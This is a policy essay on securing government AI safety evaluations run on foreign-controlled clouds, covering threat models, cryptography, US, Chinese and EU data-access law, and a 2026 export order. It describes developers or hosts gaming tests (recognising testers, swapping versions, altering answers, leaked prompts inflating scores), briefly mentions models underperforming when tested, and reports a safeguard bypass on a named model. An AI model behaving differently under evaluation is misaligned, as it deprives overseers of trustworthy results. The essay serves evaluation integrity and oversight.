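# Trusting AI safety evaluations run on infrastructure controlled by another nation

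## What a government needs from a test it does not host

An AI safety evaluation tests what an AI model can do and how it behaves, to find out whether it could cause serious harm or help someone else cause it. AI companies evaluate their own models, and since 2023 governments have run evaluations too, mostly through national AI safety or security institutes. Britain set up its institute in November 2023, and ten other countries now have similar bodies (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). The British institute assessed 30 models in two years, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026).

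Few of these institutes own the models they test, and many do not own the machines either. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, own the strongest models, which run on chips and cloud services that a few companies supply. A government that acts on such a test is trusting those companies and any government that can give them orders. Whether it should trust them depends on what it needs from the test, who controls the machines, and how much it can check for itself.

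### The running example and its parts

Suppose a national AI institute has written 1,000 secret test prompts. Some are requests for help growing a pathogen, and others are requests for help breaking into a power station's control system. A foreign company is about to release a new model, and the institute wants to know beforehand how the model responds. The company will allow a test but will not send a copy of the model, so the test runs on a cloud whose owner is from the company's country.

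The evaluating government is the state behind the institute, and it wants to rely on the test. The developer is the company that owns the model, and the host is the company that operates the machines. A host state is any government that can give binding orders to the host, the developer or the maker of the chips. There may be several host states, and they can't be identified from the data centre's location alone. The data centre could be in the institute's own capital, for example, while foreign law still applies to the data through the company that owns the building.

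A model is stored as a file of learned numbers called weights. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model, so developers guard them closely. Trask, Messing and colleagues write in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that they know of no outside evaluator that has received a readable copy of a frontier model's weights just to keep its test questions secret.

Running a model's weights requires inference code, the software that loads them, feeds in a prompt and produces the answer word by word. The answers depend partly on that code's settings and on the filters and hidden instructions that the developer adds. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year of testing, the UK AI Security Institute asks developers for two versions of each model: the one they plan to release, and one that tries to be helpful without refusing dangerous requests. It also wants to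 switch the safeguards on and off, because a refusal can hide a capability. The developer therefore chooses which of several versions counts as "the model" in the example.

The institute supplies the prompts and the software that runs and scores them. One example is the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, a free software framework for writing evaluations. In a hacking exercise from the institute's guide, the model gets a command line and three attempts to find a string of text hidden in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer. The exercise consists of a dataset of challenges, a procedure with tools for attempting them, the sandbox, and a scorer that checks the model's answer for the hidden string.

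Open-ended questions need a more elaborate grader, often a second language model applying a rubric written by human experts. Graders can make mistakes even when no one has tampered with them. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues report in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) that in a 2025 joint exercise by several national institutes, automated judging was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

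| Part of the test | Who supplies it | Who else could read or change it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer | Host |
| Inference code and settings | Developer | Host |
| Prompts | Institute | Host; also the developer, if the prompts pass through its interface |
| Tools and sandbox | Institute, sometimes with the developer's help | Host |
| Grader and rubric | Institute | Host; also the owner of the grading model |
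| Result | The host's machine | Host; also the developer, if it relays the answers |
| Processor and its secret keys | Chip maker | Anyone who steals the keys or can command the chip maker |
| Check on what the machine ran | Attestation service | Anyone who can command that service |

The last two rows concern attestation, a signed report that some modern chips can send a distant user to show what software they are running. The chip maker supplies the keys used to sign the report, and an institute can check it itself or leave that to a service. When Trask and colleagues tried out such a system on a Google model in Google's cloud, they relied on Google's own services to sign and verify the report, so Google was the developer, host and attestation service. They acknowledge that this reliance increases the trust placed in Google.

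A host state has power over the test because it can give orders to the suppliers, even though it supplies no part of the test itself. A single government may have authority over every foreign company in the table.

### Four needs

The prompts have to stay secret. If the developer sees the 1,000 prompts, they can end up in the training data of its next model even if nobody cheats, and that model will then do well on them but perhaps no better on new prompts. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in roughly half of the 31 models it examined, and another in which score inflation grew with the amount of leakage and the size of the model. Prompts about pathogens and power stations also reveal what a government is worried about and some of what it knows. In the example, a leak would not affect that day's score, which would still be correct. The institute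 would discover later, perhaps after a year, that its prompts no longer worked as a test.

Integrity requires that the right model take the right test and that the result arrive unaltered. Suppose the institute has decided that more than 50 harmful answers out of 1,000 would justify a public warning, and the true model gives 70. Somebody with access to the results could prevent the warning by changing only 20 answers, leaving 98 per cent of the file genuine. The developer could also use subtler methods, such as connecting the institute to a more cautious version of the model or tightening the filters during the test. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a dishonest company might recognise testers by their prompts or network addresses and answer them differently from everyone else.

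Baker and colleagues separate two jobs here that people easily run together. One is to check that the outputs really came from the declared model. The other is to check that this model has the properties it should have, and even a perfect set of test questions is no help with the first. *LLM Olympiad* (2026), a proposal for a sealed exam for language models, rates tests that the organiser runs on its own machines as the highest-assurance kind, because they leave the least doubt about what code ran. The institute in the example cannot have that. (There is a further worry, that a model might itself underperform when tested. It applies just as much on the institute's own computers, so foreign hosting is not to blame for it.)

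Availability means that the test can take place when the government needs it. In the example, access might disappear a week before the release date, leaving the institute with 1,000 good prompts and nothing to run them on. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the British institute has no legal power to compel companies to share models. In September 2026, the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days, but the institute's planning figures allow only one to two weeks for a light, automated round of testing from start to finish, so a gap that long could take up the entire testing period. One successful test is also not enough, because developers keep updating their models.

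Finally, the government must be able to publish what it finds. Suppose the institute does count 70 harmful answers. The access agreement might let the developer delay the report until after the release, or the host state might declare the details secret. The institute might also soften its wording because it wants to be invited back. Private evaluators already negotiate over publication rights. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes an arrangement in which four outside organisations can publish independently, though the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays. One of the four, Apollo Research, explains in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it secured the right to describe publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This right is modest but useful, because it helps readers judge how much the findings are worth.

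No government will want to publish everything, but the evaluating government needs to be the one that decides what to withhold. A list of prompts that reliably produce pathogen recipes should stay secret, and the British institute was still working out how to tell developers about findings that involve national security.

Baker and colleagues argue that a system for catching cheats is about as strong as its weakest component, because a rational cheat will target it. Similarly, a developer that wants to avoid a damaging report has no reason to break the institute's encryption if it can postpone the test.

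### Hashes, signatures and encryption

Most technical proposals for protecting a foreign-hosted test rest on three tools from cryptography.

A hash function computes a short string from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same string. Changing even one comma gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. So the developer could give the institute a hash of the weights before the test, and an inspector could later compare it with a hash of the weights in the released product. If the hashes differ, the files differ. The comparison does not show which file the host's machine loaded on the day of the test.

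A digital signature uses a pair of matching keys, a private one that the signer keeps and a public one that the signer publishes. Software uses the private key to compute the signature from the file's hash, and anyone can check it with the public key. A valid signature shows that someone who holds the private key signed exactly this file. It does not show that the contents are true, because a host can produce a valid signature for a false score.

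Encryption makes data unreadable to anyone without the right key. It protects prompts well on a disk or on their way across a network. But an ordinary processor works on readable data, so while the model processes the prompts, they sit in the machine's memory in plain text, where whoever runs the machine can read them. Enclaves, protected areas of a chip that keep memory encrypted during the computation, are designed to prevent this.

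These tools can do a great deal to protect secrecy and integrity, but almost nothing to ensure availability or publication. Encryption cannot force a company to keep a server running or a government to allow the release of an embarrassing report.

### Four kinds of host

How much protection the institute needs depends on whom it is protecting itself from.

Even an honest host can leak the prompts by accident. For example, a debugging log might record all 1,000 of them, and an engineer might later add that log to a training set. The British institute asks developers to guarantee that they will not log its prompts, which is mostly sufficient when the host is honest and competent. But Trask and colleagues think that contracts and no-logging rules can fail through inadvertence alone, and the evidence on leaked test questions supports their view.

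A commercially interested host gains from a good score, perhaps because it sells access to the model or is the developer under another name. It will probably not commit fraud, but it will take any advantage the rules allow. Trask and colleagues mention a leading laboratory that tried 27 private variants of its models on a public leaderboard and published the best scorer, which required no falsified numbers. A no-logging promise is weak protection against a company with a motive to look, so the institute would also want penalties, audits, and a fixed record of which model it is testing. These can work because a cloud company has other customers and a reputation to lose.

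A legally compelled host may be entirely honest and may dislike what it has to do, but its government has ordered it to copy the prompts or cut off the institute, possibly without telling anyone. Contractual penalties do little when the alternative is contempt of court, and the threat of reputational damage is weaker still if the order is secret. Ensuring that the host has nothing readable to hand over helps keep the test confidential, but it does not keep the test available. Even in the system that Trask and colleagues built, whoever launches the enclave can still turn it off.

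The hostile host works for a state and may have physical possession of the machines, skilled engineers, an intelligence agency's budget and plenty of patience. Encrypted memory may not be enough here because, as Trask and colleagues say, its guarantee assumes that the host and the chip maker will not collude. That assumption is reasonable for two companies with separate interests, but seems much less so when one government can command both.

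These categories describe a host at a given moment, and an honest company can become a compelled one as soon as it receives a government order. The institute will not always be able to tell which kind of host it is dealing with. Baker and colleagues list as an open problem how to determine whether a cloud provider or its customer is to blame for a violation, and whether a government was behind it. Precautions against a hostile state cost money and take time, and a testing window may be only two weeks long, so assuming the worst every time may not be practical.

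### Allies, dependent countries and rivals

Which of these hosts a government should prepare for depends a good deal on its relations with the host state.

Britain's testing of American models is an example of evaluation between friendly countries. The British institute says that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tooling and details of their safeguards, which is more than most outsiders see. A government in this position can reasonably treat sabotage of the test as unlikely. The main risks are that the host government could force the developer to follow its orders and, above all, that the testing government could lose access, as events in the autumn of 2026 showed.

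If a country depends on foreign clouds, a more secure enclave on one of them would protect its test prompts but would not reduce that dependence. Adan and colleagues examined who controlled the test design and who controlled the infrastructure in three joint exercises among national institutes. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the 2025 exercise, but according to the reports the lead institute ran them, and the scoring used the lead's instruments. Poverty is not the whole explanation, since Canada has no documented model runs in any of the exercises either, and the records do not show whether either country wanted a different role. In a separate sample of twelve African evaluation projects, those that controlled only the test design were at most partially independent. Adan and colleagues concede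 that this result follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat tests.

When rivals check each other under an agreement, Baker and colleagues call the side being examined the prover and the side examining it the verifier, terms borrowed from computer security. If the 1,000 prompts had come from a rival's institute, the verifier would have to assume from the start that the host was hostile. The prover would be just as suspicious, since a test with deep access to its best model might be a way to steal it. Each side would also distrust chips from the other's suppliers. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually overcome this distrust by using several independent methods of checking at once, but they expect the technical methods to remain open to circumvention until much more research is done.

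## Laws that reach data held abroad, and attempts to escape them

A government that wants data from a cloud company usually sends its order to the company, wherever its servers are. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which had more than 60 members in 2019, requires each member to have laws that let it compel companies on its territory to hand over stored data they control. The convention makes no exception for data kept in another country, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019), which lists Australia, Brazil, France, Ireland and Britain among the states that claim this power.

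An institute that rents machines from a foreign company needs to know which governments have authority over that company and whether the institute would be told if they demanded its data. American law matters most in practice, because American companies operate so much of the world's AI infrastructure.

### How the CLOUD Act works

Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act, in March 2018 to settle a dispute with Microsoft. Investigators in a drugs case had a warrant for a customer's data that Microsoft kept on a server in Ireland. In July 2016 a federal appeals court held that the statute behind the warrant, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, did not reach data abroad. Other American courts disagreed, and the case was before the Supreme Court when Congress changed the law.

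The change is one sentence, now section 2713 in the U.S. Code's title *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2018). It requires a provider to preserve, back up or disclose customer data within its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. Swire (2020), in *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control*, points out that this test replaces location as the deciding factor. Congress did not define control, and American courts, which have long used the same phrase in civil cases, have not agreed on its meaning. Some ask whether a company has a legal right to obtain the data, and others ask whether it could get the data in practice. A court using either test might still find that a parent company controls its European subsidiary's data, even if the parent has promised to stay out of the subsidiary's systems.

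The Act applies to email and messaging services and to "remote computing services", which offer storage or processing to the public. A commercial cloud running the institute's test would be a remote computing service, but a government computer that nobody else can rent would not.

Investigators normally obtain a warrant to get the contents of a customer's files. A judge must find probable cause that someone has committed a specific crime and that the files contain evidence of it. The statute also allows investigators to use a subpoena or a lesser court order for files in a cloud, but then they must notify the customer beforehand unless they get permission to delay. For basic account records, such as names, session times, network addresses and payment details, a subpoena is enough and they need not notify anyone. In every case, an American court must have jurisdiction over the company. This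 is easiest to show for a company located in the United States, but a court can also have jurisdiction over a foreign company that has done enough to seek American business.

A provider can challenge an order because it conflicts with foreign law. The Act sets out a procedure for this, but only where the foreign government has an agreement with the United States under the Act and gives providers similar rights of challenge. The provider must file within 14 days and must reasonably believe that the customer is neither an American nor a US resident, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the other country's law. A judge who agrees on both points must still decide whether the interests of justice favour cancelling the order, weighing factors such as the needs of the investigation, the foreign government's interest in secrecy, the penalties the provider faces and the customer's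 ties to each country. While the judge decides, the provider must preserve the data but usually does not have to hand it over. Where there is no agreement, a provider can still raise the conflict under older case law on comity, the respect that courts show to other states' laws.

Britain's agreement took effect in October 2022 and Australia's in January 2024. Each side removes the legal barriers that would stop its companies from complying with the other's orders, so British police can send a British order straight to an American company. Orders must concern serious crime, identify a particular person or account, and be open to review by an independent authority. Partner governments may not use them to target Americans. They can negotiate similar protection for their own residents, but the U.S. Department of Justice notes that both sides may still use their ordinary legal powers outside the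 agreement. An institute in a partner country therefore has a better chance of a hearing, but it is not immune from orders for its data.

### One order in the running example

Suppose the institute rents machines from an American hosting company with a data centre in the institute's own capital. Prosecutors in the United States suspect an employee of the developer of selling information about the unreleased model. They think the files from the institute's test contain evidence, and a judge grants a warrant for the account.

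The warrant goes to the host's lawyers. No American officer has to visit the data centre, and nobody has to ask the institute's government. Before they have the warrant, the prosecutors can require the host to preserve the data it already holds, first for 90 days and then for another 90. If the host had agreed to delete the institute's prompts after a two-week test, a preservation request made during the test would override that agreement.

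The institute might never find out. The government does not have to notify a customer when it uses a warrant, and it can ask the court to forbid the host from telling anyone for as long as the judge considers appropriate. The judge must agree if there is reason to believe that notice would, for instance, lead to the destruction of evidence or seriously jeopardise the investigation. If a country has an agreement, the host may still tell a designated office in that country's government that investigators have asked for the contents of an account belonging to one of its nationals or residents. The host does not have to do this, and the wording leaves some doubt about whether a government institute counts as a "national or resident".

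All this assumes that the institute is the cloud company's customer. In many tests the developer would rent the machines, because it will not let its weights leave an account it controls. The customer is then an American company, so the special challenge is unavailable, and any notice goes to the developer. An institute that wants legal standing should therefore hold at least the account that contains its prompts.

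What the host can hand over depends on who has the keys.

| Arrangement | What the host can give investigators | What it cannot give them |
|---|---|---|
| Host holds the encryption keys | Prompts, answers, scores and account records | Only what it has already deleted |
| Institute holds the keys to stored files; an ordinary machine runs the test | Scrambled files and account records; readable prompts only if someone captures them during the run | Readable copies of the stored files |
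| Institute holds the keys and releases them only to an enclave | Scrambled files and account records | Readable prompts, as long as the enclave is secure |
| Prompts pass through the developer's interface | Whatever the host stores; investigators can also send an order to the developer | Depends on what the developer keeps |

The second row is less safe than it may look. The Stored Communications Act covers data at rest, so capturing prompts from memory during the test would normally require a wiretap order, which has stricter conditions under American law. An intelligence agency might have other ways to capture them.

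Encryption limits what a company can be forced to hand over. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article from the anoni.net community, mentions that the messaging service Signal received a grand jury subpoena in October 2026 and could supply only the date the user created the account and the date of the last connection. CLOUD Act agreements are "encryption neutral", meaning they neither require companies to decrypt data nor stop a government from ordering decryption under its own laws.

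Account records remain available in every case in the table. They would show when the institute ran its test, for how long and from which network addresses, which could help the developer recognize the institute's next test.

The warrant would not alter the score, and it would give the prompts to prosecutors, not to the developer. The prompts could spread further if the case came to trial, because the defence might be entitled to see the evidence, and the defendant in this example used to work for the developer. The institute would also be unlikely to get compensation, because American law bars lawsuits against a provider for handing over data that a valid order requires.

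### Intelligence collection under FISA

Criminal warrants are poorly suited to learning what concerns a foreign government, but intelligence agencies have other powers. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), codified in the U.S. Code as *Procedures for targeting certain persons outside the United States*, lets the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence jointly authorise surveillance of foreigners abroad for up to a year at a time. A special court reviews the general procedures but does not approve individual targets. The government can then direct companies to help, including any that offer computer storage or processing to the public and, since 2024, most other service providers with access to equipment that transmits or stores communications (Congressional Research Service, *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America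 Act*, 2025).

The institute could itself be a target, because FISA's definition of a person includes organisations and foreign powers. "Foreign intelligence information" includes information about a foreign power that relates to American national security or foreign affairs, which could cover a set of prompts showing where a government thinks its power stations are weak. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* reports that US intelligence agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets under section 702 in 2025. The agencies select targets by identifiers such as email addresses, so they seem more likely to obtain the institute's information through an official's email account than through a file on a rented machine. The same article infers from the categories in Apple's transparency report that the agencies could also demand cloud files if the provider holds the keys. This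 is plausible, but the article cites no court ruling that confirms it.

An expiry clause repealed Section 702 on 12 June 2026, but the surveillance continues. Orders and directives already issued remain in force until they expire, and the court can still hold a company in contempt for defying it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the current authority lasts until 17 March 2027. Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress sits, and *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. By mid-November, Congress had not decided whether to renew the law.

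The institute would gain little protection whether Congress lets section 702 lapse or renews it with the warrant requirement that civil liberties groups want. If the section lapses, American agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. A national AI institute would automatically meet that condition, because FISA defines any component of a foreign government as a foreign power. The warrant requirement would protect Americans whose messages the agencies have collected, but not foreigners.

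### Chinese law

If the model and the cloud were Chinese, the institute would face laws with broader wording. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to demand that help. Neither article lists the kinds of help an agency may ask for or requires a judge's approval.

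Article 35 of China's Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations to cooperate when police or state security bodies collect data to protect national security or investigate crime, after those bodies complete official approval procedures. Article 36 forbids organisations in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency without the government's permission.

In the example, a Chinese agency would send its demand to the host, and the duty of secrecy would stop the host from warning the institute. If the institute later suspected that someone had tampered with the test and prosecutors in its own country asked for the host's logs, Article 36 would require the host to get Beijing's permission before supplying them.

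Lawyers disagree about how much Article 7 requires. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, has relied on an opinion from the law firm Zhong Lun that Chinese law does not authorise the government to order it to plant secret access points in its equipment. Critics reply that the text is vague and that a company has little hope of defeating a security agency in a Chinese court. A government planning a test should probably side with the critics, because it would be relying on a company to refuse an order and on a court to uphold the refusal.

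### European duties that conflict with foreign orders

European law gives a host some reason to resist foreign demands for data. Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers foreign court judgments and administrative decisions that require a company to transfer or disclose personal data. EU countries may recognise or enforce them only if they rest on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The article leaves open the regulation's other grounds for transferring data. A company that breaks the transfer rules risks a fine of up to 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

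But the article covers only personal data. A request for help growing a pathogen does not identify anybody, so most of the 1,000 prompts would fall outside it. The article would cover the names and login records of the institute's staff, which are the least valuable part of the account.

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, partly fills this gap. Article 32 requires cloud providers to take adequate measures to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU where this would conflict with European or national law. The provider must also tell the customer about a foreign request before complying. This duty does not apply to law-enforcement requests for as long as secrecy is needed to keep the investigation effective, so the institute in the example might still not learn of the warrant.

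Such a conflict does not cancel the American order. An American judge might weigh the European penalty and still enforce the warrant. The host would then have to break one law or the other, and a company with most of its business in the United States might choose to risk the European fine.

### Orders to disclose and orders to falsify

All these American and European provisions concern access to information. If a host state wanted a foreign model test to come out well, it would instead need the power to make the host change the institute's results, for example by turning 20 of the 70 harmful answers into refusals.

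The Stored Communications Act does not give American officials that power. It lets them order providers to preserve, back up and disclose data. Directives under section 702 can require assistance, but only with acquiring intelligence. The nearest American precedent for compelled engineering is the FBI's 2016 dispute with Apple, in which a judge ordered the company to write software to help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. The order relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders in support of their own jurisdiction. Apple refused, partly on free-speech grounds, and the government withdrew after finding another way into the phone, so no higher court decided the question. Even that order was meant to help carry out a valid search, whereas a false safety score would not help a court exercise its jurisdiction.

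American officials would therefore need a new statute or a very broad reading of some emergency power, and the company could object that the Constitution limits the government's power to make it say something false. Other democracies have given their governments more power to order technical changes than the United States has. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 and an Australian law of 2018 both let ministers require companies to build certain capabilities, though again to obtain information. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns American companies that foreign governments may be able to make them "alter operations" as well as disclose data. China's Article 7 is the most worrying in this respect, because a duty to "assist" has no obvious limit.

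This distinction is useful when the host is honest. The institute can expect the host's lawyers to comply with a valid warrant for the prompts and to fight an order to invent results, and employees who falsified a government's safety test might face prosecution in that government's country. A host under a gag order can't tell the institute that someone else has seen the prompts, and may have to decline to answer if asked. The law gives the institute little assurance against a hostile state, because an intelligence agency that breaks into the machine or recruits someone who works there doesn't need a legal order addressed to the company.

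### Local data centres and "sovereign" clouds

Cloud companies have offered customers assurances about foreign orders to hand over data, and the French Senate tested one of these assurances in June 2025. A committee of inquiry into public procurement asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the American authorities without France's explicit agreement. He replied under oath that he could not guarantee it, but that it had never happened, and that Microsoft resists requests it considers unfounded.

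The first part of the answer is more reliable because it follows directly from the CLOUD Act. The claim about past practice is harder to assess, because an executive in Paris might not know about a secret order served on the parent company in the United States.

Microsoft's position is common among cloud companies. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) compiled public information on 775 data centre projects outside the United States. They found that American companies operate 48 per cent of the projects by investment value, a figure they describe as an initial estimate. They use investment value as a stand-in for computing capacity, but it is an imperfect measure because the same sum buys different amounts of computing depending on the price of land, power and chips.

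The share also depends on how data centres are weighted. Counting by facility, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, writes that American companies directly operated more than a quarter of AI data centres outside the United States in 2025. The two figures are compatible if American operators tend to run the larger sites. For a foreign-hosted test, even 48 per cent may understate the reach of American law, because the study covers only the building's operator, and the developer and the chip maker could also be American.

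Companies have tried to solve this problem with "sovereign" clouds, a label that covers different arrangements. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026. It operates through German companies and employs EU residents, but Amazon still owns it. If control means a legal right to obtain data, a parent company will often control the data held by a wholly owned subsidiary. The CLOUD Act would still reach that data, although separate staff and systems would make an American order slower and more conspicuous and give European managers a chance to object.

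A second approach is for a local company to run foreign software. In France, Thales controls S3NS, which offers Google's cloud technology, and Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which offers Microsoft's. Google and Microsoft should then hold little data that they could be ordered to disclose. But they still supply the software, so a government that could interfere with an update could get the data without a disclosure order.

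France's security certificate for cloud services, SecNumCloud, requires that no single shareholder from outside the EU own more than 24 per cent of a provider, and that such shareholders together own no more than 39 per cent. The EU has found it harder to agree on such a rule, and the March 2024 draft of a common European cloud certificate dropped similar conditions that earlier drafts had contained. The European Commission has since concentrated on its own purchases, publishing a framework in October 2025 that grades cloud services on eight aspects of sovereignty, from legal jurisdiction to the supply chain. In April 2025 it had also announced a Cloud and AI Development Act, which aims to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years. Richardson and colleagues' figures suggest that more capacity in Europe would help the institute only if companies outside American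 control operated that capacity.

Foreign courts can order even a fully European company to hand over data. In September 2025 a judge in Ontario upheld an order requiring the French company OVHcloud to give Canadian police data from servers in France, Britain and Australia. French law forbids companies to hand over such evidence except through treaty channels, and OVHcloud sought a review of the decision. Canadian law reached the company despite its French ownership because it also does business in Canada. A cloud provider that sold only to its own government would be safer from such orders, but it would also be smaller and might not have the chips to run a frontier model.

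With a sovereign cloud, the institute still has to get the model onto it. The developer is unlikely to send its weights just because American courts cannot reach the host. A developer that trusts American courts and cloud companies might even prefer the original arrangement.

### Government-owned machines and digital embassies

The simplest way for the institute to avoid orders to a cloud company is to own and run its machines, which leaves no provider to receive a warrant for the prompts. This works well for models whose weights the developer has published, since the institute can download them and test them in private. It works less well if a contractor manages the machines, because the contractor may have custody of the data and may answer to another government. Owning the machines also does not remove every foreign supplier. Britain's publicly funded supercomputer Isambard-AI, for instance,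 uses chips from the American company Nvidia.

To test a closed model, the institute would need the developer to put the weights on a government machine. Some developers might agree if the machine could produce proof that nobody could copy the weights. Otherwise, the institute would protect its prompts better but have nothing to test.

A digital embassy, or data embassy, lets a state place machines abroad while keeping them under its own law. Estonia has the best-known one. It signed an agreement with Luxembourg in 2017 and keeps backup copies of important state records in a data centre there. Luxembourg treats the premises as inviolable, much like an ordinary embassy, so its officials may not enter without Estonia's consent. Bahrain went further with a 2018 law that lets foreign customers' data in its data centres remain subject to the law of the customers' home countries.

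In the running example, the institute and the developer's government could use such an arrangement by choosing a third country and agreeing by treaty that its courts and police would leave the machines alone. The treaty would bind only the states that signed it. A promise by Luxembourg not to search an Estonian server, for example, would not stop an American court from sending an order to an American company that maintains it. A digital embassy in the United States would be an odd choice because, according to the Congressional Research Service, American law allows the President to authorise some surveillance of property that a foreign power openly and exclusively controls, for up to a year and without a court order. The Attorney General must certify, among other things, that the surveillance is unlikely to pick up Americans' communications.

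Legal immunity also offers no physical protection. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East. Brookings reports that the attacks caused structural damage and cut power, and that the fire-suppression systems then caused water damage. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guard had chosen the Bahrain facility because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Foreign customers with data in that building might have had Bahrain's legal guarantee, but it would not have protected their data from the attack. An institute that rents space in a large American facility shares the risks its other customers create.

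Brookings raises the attacks mainly as a warning to the United States, which agreed in May 2025 to plans for large AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. It is also concerned that local law might compel disclosure, and that a country that comes to depend on foreign facilities might have to make political concessions. The evaluating government in the example has similar concerns. The United States would have more power than most countries to deal with these problems, but it would still face them.

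### American exports with local testing

Some Americans think the United States should sell other countries a partial solution. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating a programme to export American AI systems, and the Commerce Department asked for advice on how to run it. In its response that December, IFP argued that many governments want American technology but do not want to depend on the United States. It proposed to reassure them by building data centres in their countries and offering confidential computing, which would hide their data from the American operator. IFP notes that only 33 countries had any public cloud capacity for AI in mid-2025, so a domestic data centre would be a change for most countries.

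The part of the proposal most relevant to testing is a "Sovereign Evaluations Toolkit". A partner country would receive software for running standard tests, such as whether a model helps with chemical or biological weapons and how easily users can get around its safeguards, and hardware for running the model on its own premises. The partner could add tests for compliance with its own laws. Confidential computing would let the institute test a closed model on that hardware without being able to read the weights. IFP adds that local hosting would help the partner check that the version under test is the one the company will release.

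This would suit the institute in the example better than the other arrangements. The prompts would stay in its building, so an order to an American cloud company could obtain only whatever the hardware sent back to its supplier. The developer would keep its weights secret, and nobody would have to rely on a promise about logging.

The proposal also leaves much of the control with the United States. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to lead the design of the toolkit, and it presents the plan partly as a way to export American testing standards. The institute would need to be free to replace the supplied tests with its own and to inspect the software that ran them. It would still depend on the chip maker's assurance that the protected hardware worked as described, and on the developer's willingness to supply each new model.

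IFP recommends giving preference to cloud services that American companies operate, even where the data centre is in the customer's country. One advantage it lists for the United States is that the operator can revoke access if necessary. An American company could therefore still turn off the service even if the partner had encrypted prompts, a data centre at home and its own tests installed.

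## How a host state can stop a foreign test

In June 2026 the US government showed that a letter was enough to make an American company cut off its foreign users.

### The June 2026 order

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released its newest model in two forms. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked some work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had looser safeguards and went only to vetted users. A researcher at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government about it, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026).

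At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, which administers most American export controls. The letter ordered it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The bypass was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work.

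Anthropic obeyed the same day. It could not block only foreigners at such short notice, so it turned off both models for everyone, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but the order made no exception for allied governments.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter that exempted a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, a description that would not fit a foreign testing institute. Fable 5 stayed under the original order.

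Commerce lifted all the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide the next day. In return, Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026). The Free Press Journal reports that a new filter blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Anthropic also said that the US government's AI testers had examined both the old and the new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If so, the order was probably not a response to a failed test.

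Sometimes the government could limit access with a request instead of an order. On the day of the second letter, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and told the government who they were. By mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026).

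### "Is informed" letters and deemed exports

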